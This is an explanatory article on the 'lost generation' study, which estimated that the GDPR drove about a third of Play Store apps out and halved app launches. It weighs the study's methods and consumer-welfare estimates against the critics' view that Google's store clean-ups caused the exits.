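# GDPR and the disappearance of smartphone apps: the "lost generation" study and the dispute over it

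## What the study measured: the apps that left and the apps that never came

The European Union passed its law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. In May 2022 four economists, Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, published an estimate of its effect on smartphone apps, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, the main shop for Android phones, and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the launch of new ones by about half. They also concluded that consumers would in the long run lose about a third of the value they get from apps. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied in the same month that other causes may explain the disappearances better.

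The paper came out in the working-paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates papers for discussion without peer review. It does not seem to have been published in a journal since. In a curriculum vitae updated in January, Waldfogel (2026) lists it under "Active Working Papers" with a date of August 2020. Kesler also lists it as a working paper on his website, and the NBER's entry for Janßen and colleagues still had no journal reference in November 2026. The figures in circulation date from May 2022.

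### A developer's duties under the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, expressly including location data and online identifiers. An app that shows targeted ads or records its user's location nearly always processes such data. The regulation's duties fall mainly on whoever decides why and how the data is processed, usually the developer.

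The developer needs one of six legal grounds for each use of the data. The best known is consent. A developer who relies on it must be able to prove that the user agreed, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Other grounds include performing a contract with the user and pursuing a "legitimate interest" that the user's own rights do not outweigh. Janßen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the rule when they write that developers must obtain consent to go on processing user data. A navigation app can probably use a location to give directions without separate consent, but selling the same location to advertisers is much harder to justify without it.

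Users can also ask to see, correct, erase or transfer their data, and they can restrict or object to its use, so the developer needs a way to respond. Security measures must match the risk. If data leaks, the developer normally has 72 hours to tell the authorities.

The regulation gives small developers limited relief. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff need not keep formal records of their processing unless it is "not occasional", so an app that collects data every time someone opens it will have difficulty qualifying for the exemption. A private firm must appoint a data protection officer, a specialist who oversees its compliance, only if its core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, although national law can require one in other cases. Janßen and colleagues list the officer among the things developers needed but don't mention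 this limit.

Fines come in two tiers. For breaches of the rules on consent or users' rights, the maximum is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failures of security or record-keeping, it is 10 million euros or 2 percent, again whichever is higher. Authorities must keep each fine proportionate, so a hobbyist was never likely to face anything near 20 million euros, but one reading the law in early 2018 may still have worried.

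The GDPR also applies to developers outside the EU if they offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the regulation, gave two examples involving apps in draft guidelines of November 2018. The GDPR applies to an American start-up with no office in Europe if it offers tourists a city map app that works in Paris and Rome. It does not apply to an American news app aimed only at the US market, even when a US citizen downloads it on holiday in Europe. In a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), Waldfogel said that the GDPR "essentially binds on the whole planet". That overstates the law's scope, but the GDPR does apply to most apps that seek a worldwide audience.

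### Why fewer launches and more exits

Apps earn money from their users, through download prices and in-app purchases, and from advertisers. Only 6 percent of the apps in the study had a download price. Users spent $43.6 billion in Google's and Apple's stores in 2016 and $83.6 billion in 2019. Mobile advertising brought in $80.7 billion and $189.2 billion in the same two years, so roughly two thirds of the money came from ads. Targeted ads rely on personal data, so a developer's ads are less valuable when users refuse consent. The size of that loss is disputed, and Janßen and colleagues themselves cite studies in which the remaining users become more valuable and make up for those who drop out.

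The study's model starts with a developer deciding whether to build an app. The developer cannot know the app's true revenue, ρ, and works from an estimate, r = ρ + ε, where ε is a random error. Building the app costs C₀, and the developer goes ahead if r is greater than C₀. The GDPR adds a compliance cost, which raises the total cost to C₁, and reduces expected revenue by Δ. The developer then builds the app only if r − Δ is greater than C₁.

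The calculation is different for an app already in the store, because its developer has paid to build it and knows what it earns. The decision now depends on whether ρ − Δ, the revenue still to come, covers the cost of making the app comply with the law, which is lower than the cost of building an app from scratch.

The law can stop developers from building moderately promising apps, but it removes existing apps only if they have very little left to earn. Suppose an app costs 10,000 euros to build and the developer expects it to earn 12,000. If the law adds 1,500 to the cost and takes 1,000 off the revenue, the expected 11,000 no longer covers the cost of 11,500, and nobody builds the app. An identical app already in the store survives, because the developer has already paid to build it and the 11,000 it can still earn easily covers the extra 1,500. An old app with 2,000 left to earn is withdrawn,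 because the law cuts that to 1,000, which doesn't cover the extra cost.

The timing should differ as well. A new app earns its money over the months and years after launch, so a developer who knew about the law in 2017 already had reason to hold back. The owner of a weak existing app had no reason to leave early, because the app could keep earning revenue until May 2018. Under the model, exits should therefore jump suddenly when the law takes effect, while entry (the launch of new apps) should fall and may start falling earlier.

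### Finding 4.1 million apps

Google publishes no catalogue of its store, so Janßen and colleagues built one. They started with an incomplete list from the website AndroidPIT and looked up each app in the Play Store. Every lookup returned Google's suggestions of "similar apps", and they added any that were missing from their list. They repeated this each quarter from October 2015 until July 2016, by which time the only suggestions missing from the list were newly launched apps. From then until the autumn of 2019, they looked up every app on the list once a quarter, from Germany, and recorded whether it was still in the store, its number of user ratings, its installation range, and the permissions it requested. The final count was 4,098,275 apps.

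Janßen and colleagues count an app as an exit when it disappears from the store, and they date the exit to the last quarter in which they saw the app. They tried other definitions, such as an absence of three or four consecutive quarters, and got very similar patterns. They also searched the store from the United States and several other countries outside Europe to check that the missing apps had not merely left the German version. The measure cannot distinguish between a developer withdrawing an app and Google removing it.

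Launches were harder to count because a new app entered the data only once Google suggested it alongside another app. Janßen and colleagues caught 44 percent of apps in the quarter of their launch and another 26 percent in the next quarter. After four quarters they had 89 percent. Their data end five quarters after the GDPR took effect, so the apps launched under the new law had the least time to turn up.

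This could have made entry appear to fall when it hadn't. If developers had launched 200,000 apps every quarter, then with those discovery rates the data would show about 140,000 launches in the second-to-last quarter and about 88,000 in the last, which a careless reader of the chart would mistake for a collapse.

The remedy is to compare birth cohorts at equal ages. A birth cohort is all the apps launched in the same quarter. Janßen and colleagues count how many apps of each cohort they had found in its first quarter, then by its second quarter, and so on. They set the first-quarter count for a 2019 cohort against the first-quarter count for a 2017 cohort, and never against a total that had two more years to grow. All these counts then go into one regression:

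y(t,v) = μ(t−v) + η(v) + ε(t,v)

Here y is the logarithm of the number of apps launched in quarter v and observed in quarter t. The term μ depends only on the cohort's age, t − v, and accounts for the slow discovery of apps. The term η measures the remaining difference between cohorts, and ε is the error. The headline figure comes from replacing η with a marker for whether the cohort launched after the GDPR.

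The correction assumes that Google's suggestions revealed new apps equally fast before and after May 2018. If Google had changed its suggestions in that period, an age effect estimated over all the years would not remove the distortion. Counts from AppBrain, a firm that compiles its own Play Store statistics, offer some reassurance because they also show launches falling from roughly 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000.

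### The exits and the missing launches

The store held 2.1 million apps in July 2016 and 2.8 million at the end of 2017. By the end of 2018 the number had fallen by almost a million, or about 32 percent. AppBrain's figures for 2018 show a 31 percent drop.

Exits averaged about 100,000 a quarter up to the third quarter of 2017 and reached 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. In the year around the law's arrival, 1.4 million apps left, which Janßen and colleagues estimate was about 1.1 million more than usual. The "third" in their summary covers two similar figures. The stock of apps shrank by 32 percent even after counting new launches, and about a third of the apps in the market exited in the three quarters around May 2018. Those apps had a combined market share of only 3.3 percent. This fits the model, in which weak apps leave, as does the timing of the spike.

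The regression for entry gives a coefficient of −0.639 on the post-GDPR marker. Because the outcome is a logarithm, this means cohorts after the GDPR were about 52.8 percent as large as those before it (e^(−0.639) ≈ 0.528), a fall of 47.2 percent. The standard error is 0.148, so the estimate is less precise than the decimal suggests, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 30 percent to one of about 60 percent.

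The timing of the fall in launches is less clear than that of the exits. In one passage, Janßen and colleagues write that launches held at about 200,000 a quarter until the middle of 2017 and then declined as the GDPR approached, as expected if developers were looking ahead. In another, they describe the cohort estimates as nearly flat until the law took effect. They also counted mentions of the GDPR on developer forums and found that developers hardly discussed it before the beginning of 2018. Developers who had not noticed the law cannot have held back apps because of it, so a decline in the second half of 2017 would need some other explanation, at least in part.

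The model also implies that if an app now needs more revenue to be worth building, the apps that do get built should have more users on average. They did, but the size of the increase is unclear. Janßen and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.489 and interpret it in the text as a rise of 48.9 percent. The conversion they used for entry gives 63.1 percent, which is the figure in their results table, while their summary of findings says "about a quarter". All three figures show an increase, but they differ too much to be a reliable measure of how much the law raised costs.

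### What German developers reported

In October 2019 the team also sent a questionnaire to German developers with apps in the Play Store, and got about 650 usable answers. About 39 percent developed apps as a hobby and 38 percent worked in a company, while most of the rest were self-employed without staff. Half had published no more than two apps. Only 42.6 percent earned any money from apps, and 62.4 percent collected no personally identifiable data.

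Nearly all of them had heard of the GDPR, and 60.6 percent thought it was effective at improving data protection. But about 85 percent named administrative burdens as a challenge, 48 percent additional costs, and 36 percent a lack of knowledge about the details. Some had paid for legal advice or an outside data protection officer. Such costs are largely fixed, so a firm with fifty apps pays less per app than a developer with one.

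The paper is inconsistent about removals. In the main text, Janßen and colleagues write that one in seven developers removed an app from the market because of the new requirements and costs. In the appendix, they report that 13.7 percent had taken at least one app down temporarily and 6.5 percent, about one in fifteen, had deleted one for good. The one-in-seven figure therefore refers to temporary removals, some of which may have lasted only as long as it took to rewrite a privacy policy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a plain-language digest that more people have probably read than the appendix, gives the larger figure without this qualification.

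The revenue answers also need careful reading. According to the main text, 38 percent of developers who used ads reported a decline in revenue, as did almost all of those who sold data to third parties. In the appendix, the 38 percent are respondents with revenues for whom advertising had become less important, and most saw no large change in their revenue streams. The data sellers made up 1 percent of the respondents who earned money, or about three people.

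Janßen and colleagues point out that only developers still making apps in October 2019 could answer the survey. Those who had quit by then may be the ones the law hit hardest, so the true effects could be larger. They could also be smaller, because developers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer 31 questions about the GDPR, and the appendix gives no response rate.

Another 8.6 percent said they had held back an app they had already prepared, which is direct testimony that the law stopped some launches. That share is far below the 47 percent fall, but the question covered only apps that were ready for launch, and the model implies that most of the missing apps were never started.

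## How missing apps become a loss to consumers

Users lost little from the mass exit of apps in 2018. The apps that left held on average 3.3 percent of usage, and Waldfogel told the Technology Policy Institute that their departure was "not a big deal". The estimated loss of a third of consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay for them, comes from apps that developers never launched.

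An app that was never launched has no users to count, so Janßen and colleagues infer the loss to consumers from the difficulty of predicting success. If developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, a law that discourages launches removes future successes along with failures.

### Hits that nobody saw coming

Waldfogel had already made this argument about music. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016) asked what listeners gained when cheap digital production tripled the number of new releases between 2000 and 2008. They borrowed the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about films, "nobody knows anything", to describe how hard it is to predict a new product's success. If record labels could foresee sales perfectly, lower costs would add only songs less popular than those already on sale, and listeners would gain little.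 If labels are partly guessing, some of the extra songs turn out to be hits. Using a forecasting model that explained about a third of the differences in songs' appeal, they estimated that the extra releases were worth nearly twenty times as much to listeners as under perfect foresight.

The GDPR raised costs, so the same reasoning applies in reverse. If a developer abandoned an app that looked barely profitable and the forecast was accurate, consumers lost an app that few people would have used. If the forecast was poor, the app might have had anywhere from fifty users to fifty million.

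To test how accurate forecasts are, Janßen and colleagues applied the regression they had used for launches to several measures of success. If forecasts are worthless, the new cohorts' later usage should fall by the same percentage as launches, but if forecasts are perfect, usage should hardly fall at all.

| Measure, for cohorts born after the GDPR | Fall |
|---|---|
| Apps launched | 47.2% |
| Apps reaching 10,000 installations | 43.7% |
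| Apps reaching 100,000 installations | 40.0% |
| Usage relative to the number of Android users | 45.3% |
| Usage without that adjustment | 32.4% |

These numbers suggest that an app's success is hard to predict. About a fifth of a cohort's apps reach 10,000 installations within four quarters, and about one in twenty reaches 100,000. If only hopeless apps had gone missing, the number of such successes would barely have changed. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the data are consistent with success being completely unpredictable, and they base their main estimate on that assumption.

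But a little foresight also fits the data, perhaps better. The fall is smaller when the threshold for success is higher, and the gap between 47.2 and 40.0 percent is statistically significant. The gap between launches and relative usage is not significant, but that test is much less precise and could easily miss a real difference. Relative usage also depends on an adjustment for the number of Android users, which grew from 2 billion in May 2017 to 2.5 billion in May 2019. That growth may also inflate the installation figures, because an equally appealing app reaches 100,000 installations more easily when there are more phones.

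The 63 percent rise in usage per app in the paper's results table also casts some doubt on the main estimate. If developers couldn't tell good ideas from bad, the apps launched after the law would have been no better than earlier ones. Their usage would have risen only because there were more phones and fewer rivals, and in the model even the full long-run loss of rivals raises usage per app by less than a third. Developers probably screened out some of the weaker ideas.

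An earlier episode also suggests that developers have some foresight. In March 2014, Google split its six categories of games into eighteen, which made games easier to find. Ershov (2021), in *Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets*, found that launches of games then rose by 34 percent relative to other apps, and that the quality of new games fell, judging by user ratings and other measures. So the apps that appear only when conditions improve seem somewhat worse than the rest.

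### The demand model

Losing a hit matters less if another app does the same job. To allow for this, Janßen and colleagues use a nested logit model, a standard way of estimating how people choose among many products. Each quarter, every Android user picks one new app or none. The utility that user i gets from app j is

u(i,j) = δ(j) + ζ(i) + (1 − σ)ε(i,j)

Here δ is the app's average appeal, ζ is the user's liking for apps in general, and ε is the user's particular taste for this app. The substitution parameter σ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, particular tastes have no effect and the apps are perfect substitutes. Near 0, each app offers its users something that the others don't.

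Google doesn't publish how much people use each app, so the study measures usage by the number of new user ratings in a quarter. Apps with more installations do get more ratings, but an app that repeatedly asks people for a rating will look more popular than it is. The estimation also leaves out 56 percent of the observations because they have no positive usage figure.

Janßen and colleagues estimate σ from how total usage changes with the number of apps. σ is close to 1 if new apps only take users from existing ones, leaving total usage flat, and close to 0 if total usage grows in step with the number of apps. A plain regression gives 0.996, but Aguiar and Waldfogel point out that this kind of equation has a product's market share on both sides, which can mechanically push the estimate upwards. Janßen and colleagues therefore use only the part of the variation in market shares that the number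 of apps predicts. They get 0.361, which implies that 1 percent more apps raises total usage by roughly 0.64 percent.

They trust this method because the GDPR changed the number of apps by raising developers' costs, not by changing users' tastes. That is sensible, but the reported standard error of 0.004 greatly understates the uncertainty in σ. The regression has nearly 14 million observations, but the number of apps in the store changes only once a quarter, over about three years. Anything else that changed in those years, such as people's readiness to rate apps, could affect the estimate. Much of the variation also comes from the mass exit of apps that hardly anyone used, which is poor evidence of how people manage without an app they like.

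Aguiar and Waldfogel had warned of a related problem in their music study. Countries where people are keener on music may have both more songs on sale and more purchases, which makes extra songs seem to attract more new spending than they do. They estimated σ at 0.533 using the number of songs and at 0.751 using each country's population, and preferred the second figure.

### Working out the loss

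The model's formula for consumer surplus is

CS = (M/α) × ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ(j)/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

M is the number of Android users, and the sum runs over all available apps. α measures how strongly a higher price puts users off and converts utility into dollars. It cancels out of the ratio of surplus after the law to surplus before it, so it doesn't affect the percentage loss.

If 47.2 percent of apps vanish at random, the sum falls to about 0.528 of its old value. Raising that to the power 1 − 0.361, or 0.639, gives 0.665. Consumer surplus is nearly proportional to the sum raised to this power when that term is small, so the loss is about 33 percent. Losing almost half the apps reduces consumer surplus by only a third because some users switch to the apps that remain, which the exponent accounts for. Janßen and colleagues did the full calculation with the apps available in the second quarter of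 2017, averaged it over 500 random draws, and got a loss of 31.9 percent.

Critics dispute that the law caused the whole fall in launches. If it caused half of the fall, a 23.6 percent drop in launches, the same shortcut gives 0.764 to the power 0.639, or 0.842, which is a loss of about 16 percent. Both shortcut results are rough illustrations that do not appear in the paper.

### How far the estimate moves

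The loss depends heavily on how well developers can predict an app's appeal. Janßen and colleagues also simulated developers with slight foresight, and found that a correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual appeal reproduces the measured falls in successful apps. With that correlation, the loss is 17.5 percent, slightly more than half the headline figure.

Forecasts with a correlation of only 0.12 explain less than 2 percent of the differences in apps' appeal, compared with about a third in the music study. Even such weak foresight matters a lot, because it is enough to save many of the hugely popular apps that provide most of the value. The average app in the data had about 130,000 installations, although only about one in twenty reached 100,000 in its first year. If appeal follows a bell curve, then by a rough calculation an average app has a 47 percent chance of being among the missing,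 while an app five standard deviations above average has only about a 25 percent chance.

Under the formula, the lower estimate of a 17.5 percent loss implies that the missing apps would have held roughly a quarter of usage. But the measured fall in the new cohorts' usage was 45.3 percent, or 32.4 percent without the adjustment for Android users. The paper doesn't reconcile the counts of successful apps, which support the smaller loss, with the usage figures, which support the larger one.

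The loss is also smaller if apps are closer substitutes. It is about 13 percent with σ at 0.75, almost exactly the value Aguiar and Waldfogel preferred for songs, and about 34 percent with σ at 0.25. Janßen and colleagues vary one assumption at a time, but both could be wrong at once. By the rough formula, slight foresight and a σ of 0.75 would together reduce the loss to about 7 or 8 percent.

Nested logit models tend to exaggerate what consumers gain from additional products, and therefore what they lose when products go missing. Changing σ doesn't fix this. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, explain that a nested logit gives every new product its own dimension of taste, however many products already exist. In the model, the two-millionth app is as distinct from its rivals as the third was, whereas in a real market new products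 increasingly resemble existing ones. The error seems likely in an app store full of near-identical torch and wallpaper apps.

Crowding can also harm consumers directly, because apps compete for a limited number of visible places. The published version of the games study, Ershov's *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets* (2024), estimates that congestion wipes out 40 percent of what consumers gain from greater variety. The model behind the 32 percent figure doesn't include congestion. But *Measuring Benefits from New Products in Markets with Information Frictions* (2023) concludes from data on American hard drives that researchers who ignore search problems underestimate the gains from new products. Ershov's result is the closer match because it comes from Google's own app store.

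### When the loss arrives

The 32 percent loss in users' benefit is a long-run figure that applies once every app in the store belongs to one of the smaller cohorts launched under the GDPR. Apps in the sample were on average 6.5 quarters old, and one in ten was about four years old or more. Replacing them all takes years, so users did not lose a third of their benefit in 2018 or 2019.

For the store to shrink by 47.2 percent, launches also have to stay low, and apps have to last as long as they did before. Launches had not recovered by 2020, when AppBrain's data showed about 60,000 a quarter. If developers with fewer rivals keep their apps going longer, the store will shrink by less.

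In each random draw, the most popular app in the store has the same 47.2 percent chance of vanishing as one that nobody opens. This makes sense as a picture of a distant future in which new hits have replaced all the present ones. But the law didn't undo the launch of the hugely popular apps that already existed in 2018, and if those keep their users for decades, much of the loss is a long way off.

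### Whether there were too many apps

Fewer apps could in principle benefit society. A developer counts all the revenue a new app will earn, including revenue taken from other apps, but society gains only the value the app adds. Free entry can therefore lead to too many apps when each has a fixed development cost.

Janßen and colleagues find that the number of apps before the GDPR was efficient only if consumer surplus was at least 0.863 times developers' revenue. Their figures imply that an app earning $100 added about $54 to total revenue and took the other $46 from rivals, so users had to get at least $46 of extra value from it. The estimated surplus is well above this minimum. There would have been too many apps only if the true surplus was less than 28 percent of the estimate.

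That is a wide margin, but it depends on converting the surplus into dollars, which is the weakest part of the model. The test also leaves out congestion, which would make excessive entry more likely.

### Setting the privacy gain against the loss

In dollars, consumer surplus falls from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter, an annual loss of $28.74 for each of 2 billion users. The conversion to dollars depends on the estimated effect of price on demand, and nearly all the apps are free. Janßen and colleagues say they have no compelling way to isolate that effect and do not rely heavily on the dollar value.

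According to the American Economic Association's *Product variety and congestion effects online* (2024), the new categories and the 34 percent increase in games were worth nearly $70 million a year to more than 100 million American users before congestion, or at most 70 cents each. That estimate covers only games and a much shorter period than the long-run figure of $28.74, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap is a reason for caution.

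Users also gained some privacy, which offsets part of the loss. The average app requested 1.42 privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards. Janßen and colleagues assume that a person uses 45 apps and that each permission costs the user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year. On these assumptions, the privacy gain is worth $1.13 to $11.25 per user a year, well below the $28.74 loss. The gap is much smaller under their alternative assumptions, which give a loss of 17.5 or 13 percent. Scaled in proportion, those losses are about $16 and $12 a year, the second close to the top of the privacy range. The gap also narrows if the price effect is two and a half times as strong as estimated.

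The privacy values are no more reliable. The upper one comes from *Privacy tradeoffs in smartphone applications*, where Savage and Waldman (2015) found that a representative consumer would pay $1.19 to conceal their location from an app, $4.05 to conceal their contacts, and sums in between for other data. The underlying survey, described in Savage (2013), covered 1,726 people in seven American cities. The payments were one-time sums for each app, but the comparison with the GDPR treats them as yearly, which inflates the gain for anyone who keeps an app longer than a year. Only part of the improvement in privacy can be attributed to the law. The share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell by 6.5 percentage points after it took effect, but by only 2.3 once the regression allows for the existing trend.

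Counting the permissions an app requests misses most of what the GDPR regulates. An app can request the same access as before and still store data more securely, stop selling it, or delete it when the user asks.

Janßen and colleagues also looked for evidence in users' behaviour that they value privacy. When they added permissions to the demand model, apps that asked for more data appeared more attractive. An obvious explanation is that such apps often do more. A map, for example, works better with access to the user's location. Comparing each app with itself over time partly controls for such differences between apps, and the effect then became statistically insignificant.

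Users may value privacy even if it has little effect on which apps they choose, because they can hardly pick the more private of two apps if they don't know what either does with their data. Waldfogel conceded in the Technology Policy Institute interview that people "don't always know what they're buying" and that regulation may still be sensible. Users' choices also wouldn't reveal harm to other people, since someone who gives an app access to their contacts exposes the details of people who never installed it.

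## Was it the law or the app stores?

Janßen and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the developer had removed an app. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, argued that Google had removed most of the missing apps, and that the study had attributed a store clean-up to the GDPR.

Kollnig and Binns object that the study has no control group of comparable apps that the law didn't affect. They also doubt that a European law could do so much damage when Europe supplied less than 18 percent of Play Store revenue in 2018 and none of the ten countries with the most Play Store downloads was in the EU. Apple's App Store came under the same law and saw no similar drop. Google, meanwhile, was getting better at detecting bad apps and, by their account, had begun to remove outdated ones for the first time. Apple charges developers $99 a year while Google charges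 $25 once, so abandoned apps had been piling up in the Play Store for ten years. They accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but they think nobody can say how many without data from Google.

The revenue argument is weaker than it looks because the 18 percent seems to count only what users spend in the store, while most app revenue comes from advertising. Fines under the GDPR also depend on worldwide turnover, so a developer with a small European audience can still face a large risk. Kollnig and Binns add that downloads rose by about 16 percent during 2018, which is unsurprising if hardly anyone used the apps that disappeared.

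### When the apps left

Janßen and colleagues rely heavily on the spike in exits in the quarter when the law took effect. But quarterly data can't show exactly when apps left, and the daily AppBrain counts that Kollnig and Binns plotted show several separate falls. On 29 March 2018 (they misprint the year as 2019), the Play Store shrank by 116,654 apps in one day. It lost another half a million by the end of April and then held steady. On 19 May, six days before the GDPR applied, the count began to fall again, and by October it had fallen by another 750,000.

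Roughly 45 percent of the decline came in March and April. Some developers may have left early out of caution, since they had started discussing the GDPR on forums at the beginning of the year. But the owners of more than 100,000 apps are unlikely to have all withdrawn them on the same Thursday. That drop looks like the result of a decision by Google, or possibly a correction to AppBrain's count. Waldfogel partly conceded the point when he told the Technology Policy Institute that there was "some earlier exit" as Google did its own clean-up.

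The second fall fits the law much better because it began just before the deadline. It lasted more than four months, which suggests that either many developers reacted late or something else contributed.

### Which apps left

In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review of GDPR studies, Johnson (2022) explains that a control group is hard to find because the law reaches beyond Europe and international firms often make the same changes everywhere because it is cheaper. Johnson describes the app study as a before-after comparison.

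Janßen and colleagues tried to compare countries, using contact addresses, email endings and similar clues to work out where 40.1 percent of developers were based. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of the apps made in the EU left the store. The share ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent for apps made in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected the whole world, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same numbers.

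The clean-up is the simpler explanation. The GDPR doesn't cover a Japanese app made only for users in Japan. A developer with few European users could have stopped offering the app in Europe, yet the missing apps had also gone from stores elsewhere. A later EU law had a more local effect. In February 2025 Apple removed over 135,000 apps from its EU stores because their developers had not declared whether they were traders, according to ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025). The comparison is imperfect because Apple chose where to remove those apps, whereas a worried hobbyist in 2018 may have found it easier to delete an app everywhere than to work out where the law applied.

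Other studies have made comparisons. Johnson cites one by Kircher and Foerderer that compared American app start-ups with American start-ups making business software, and found a small increase in closures among the app firms after the GDPR. *Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on the Global Mobile App Market*, by Li, Lee and colleagues, compared European and foreign apps in Apple's store over 26 months. Foreign apps took a larger share of the top performers in the EU, and in a summary for the Thunderbird School of Global Management, Li put the shift at about 7 percent of the top 30 free apps. We can't tell from either result how many apps the law drove out of the Play Store.

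Of the apps in the store just before the GDPR took effect, 29.7 percent of those with at least one privacy-sensitive permission left within a quarter, against 15.6 percent of the rest. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law had an effect, but Google's own privacy rules could have done the same. In early 2017 Google warned that it would hide or remove apps that requested sensitive data without a valid privacy policy, and gave developers until 15 March to comply. Because the number of apps didn't visibly fall in 2017, Kollnig and Binns believe that Google carried out this purge in 2018. That reasoning is close to circular, since the purge is supposed to explain the fall in 2018.

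Google's own figures are also evidence against a privacy purge on that scale. Ahn (2019) wrote in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2018* that Google had rejected or removed "tens of thousands" of apps that year for breaking its rules on user data. If about half of some 2.5 million apps had sensitive permissions, the gap between 29.7 and 15.6 percent amounts to roughly 180,000 apps, so Google's privacy rules could explain about half of the gap at most. Removals for other reasons may explain more of it. Kollnig and Binns had come across many clones, often copies of paid apps with advertising trackers added, and a purge of clones would disproportionately remove apps that collect a lot of data.

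The 15.6 percent exit rate for apps without sensitive permissions is surprisingly high, nearly four times the rate of about 4 percent for all apps in a normal quarter. The GDPR covered some of these apps, because an app can track its users through an advertising identifier without requesting a sensitive permission. Still, the exits reached well beyond the apps with the most obvious privacy problems.

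Janßen and colleagues also found that the apps that left had received fewer updates and were less likely to offer in-app purchases. They argue that developers without in-app purchases depended more on data, and that developers who rarely updated an app were unwilling to pay for compliance. But if app stores had purged neglected apps, the removed apps would have had much the same traits.

In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) studied nearly two million Android apps and found little change in how many contained third-party tracking. Many developers seem to have stayed without changing their practices. That weakens the idea that the law forced developers to comply or leave, although fear of a fine could still have pushed some out.

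### What Google was removing

The critics' most specific claim, made by Kollnig and Binns, is that Google announced a minimum "API level" in December 2017 and then removed apps that had not been updated by the deadline. An app's target API level is the version of Android it is designed for. But in the announcement, *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, Cunningham (2017) wrote that existing apps "not receiving updates are unaffected". The rule applied to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from November 2018, so it can't have caused the exits in spring 2018.

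But Google was also removing many apps for other reasons. Janßen and colleagues note that it took down more than 700,000 in 2017, but argue that its policy changes came well before the GDPR or long after it. They overlook 2018 itself, when Google introduced a series of new policies and, according to Ahn, suspended over 66 percent more apps than the year before. If "suspended" means "taken down", which Ahn doesn't make clear, Google removed about 1.16 million apps in 2018. The increase of roughly 460,000 would be about two fifths of the 1.1 million extra exits in the study. The share could be smaller, because some of the removed apps probably came and went between the study's quarterly checks.

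Google's removals may account for most app exits even in an ordinary year. *iOS Developers Ship 29% Fewer Apps In 2017, The First Ever Decline* (Ariel, 2018) counted 1.5 million Android launches in 2017, using data from the analytics firm Appfigures. The Play Store grew by about 30 percent that year, or roughly 830,000 apps, to reach 3.6 million. About 670,000 apps must therefore have left. That is close to the number Google took down, although these are rounded estimates and the two counts may not cover the same apps.

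Apps removed in a purge should also be concentrated among certain developers. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) examined more than a million apps that disappeared from Apple's store over 18 months. A limited number of developers had made most of them, and 73 percent of the developers affected lost every app they had released. Ahn likewise attributed over 80 percent of severe violations on Google Play to repeat offenders and abusive networks. If hundreds of apps from the same accounts vanished together in 2018, Google probably removed them, whereas the law is the likelier cause if many developers each lost their weakest app. Janßen and colleagues don't break down the exits by developer, though that would be an obvious next step.

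### Apple's store as a check on Google

Kollnig and Binns call Apple's store the "natural control group". It can help isolate Google's role, but it can't show what would have happened without the GDPR, because the law covers iPhone apps too. The number of apps in Apple's store didn't change between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 to 1.96 million.

The total number of apps in Apple's store held steady, so exits can't have much exceeded launches. The store added at most about 200,000 new apps a quarter, which means no more than about 10 percent of its apps can have left in the second quarter. Waldfogel said in the podcast that exits had also risen on Apple's store, but he called the data "fragmentary". For Apple's store, the paper gives figures only for launches.

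Apple's annual fee makes the comparison less decisive. The fee had already given developers a reason to drop apps that earned almost nothing, and in the study's model, the GDPR removes those same apps. Apple had also removed many old apps in 2017. The law would therefore have driven fewer apps out of Apple's store even if Janßen and colleagues are right about Google's.

More recent events show that Google can shrink its store this much without a new privacy law. The Play Store fell from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million in April 2025, a drop of 47 percent, according to Appfigures data in Android Authority's *Millions of Android apps have disappeared from the Play Store this year* (2025). Apple's store grew slightly, from 1.6 to 1.64 million. Google announced stricter quality standards in July 2024, and Shein (2024) reported in *Google Removing Poor-Quality Android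 Apps From Play Store to Boost Engagement* that removals began on 31 August. The targets included apps that only displayed a PDF or a single wallpaper.

Google confirmed that the tougher rules had played a big part. From February 2025, an EU rule also required developers to publish their names and addresses or risk removal from EU stores. That rule may have contributed, but Apple's store grew under the same rule. The decline had started before Google's crackdown, and Appfigures could not explain why.

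The resemblance between 2024 and 2018 supports the critics. But Google announced the policy in 2024 and later acknowledged its effect, while Kollnig and Binns cite no announcement that would explain the sudden drop in March 2018.

### The fall in launches

The predicted loss to consumers comes almost entirely from apps that were never launched, and Kollnig and Binns say much less about those. They suggest that Google's stricter reviews and new search methods "might be important factors". Janßen and colleagues reply with data from the firm AppMonsta, which show that launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter until mid-2017 to about 100,000 by late 2018. Google's rules can't have stopped developers from launching iPhone apps, so Janßen and colleagues attribute the decline on both stores to the GDPR.

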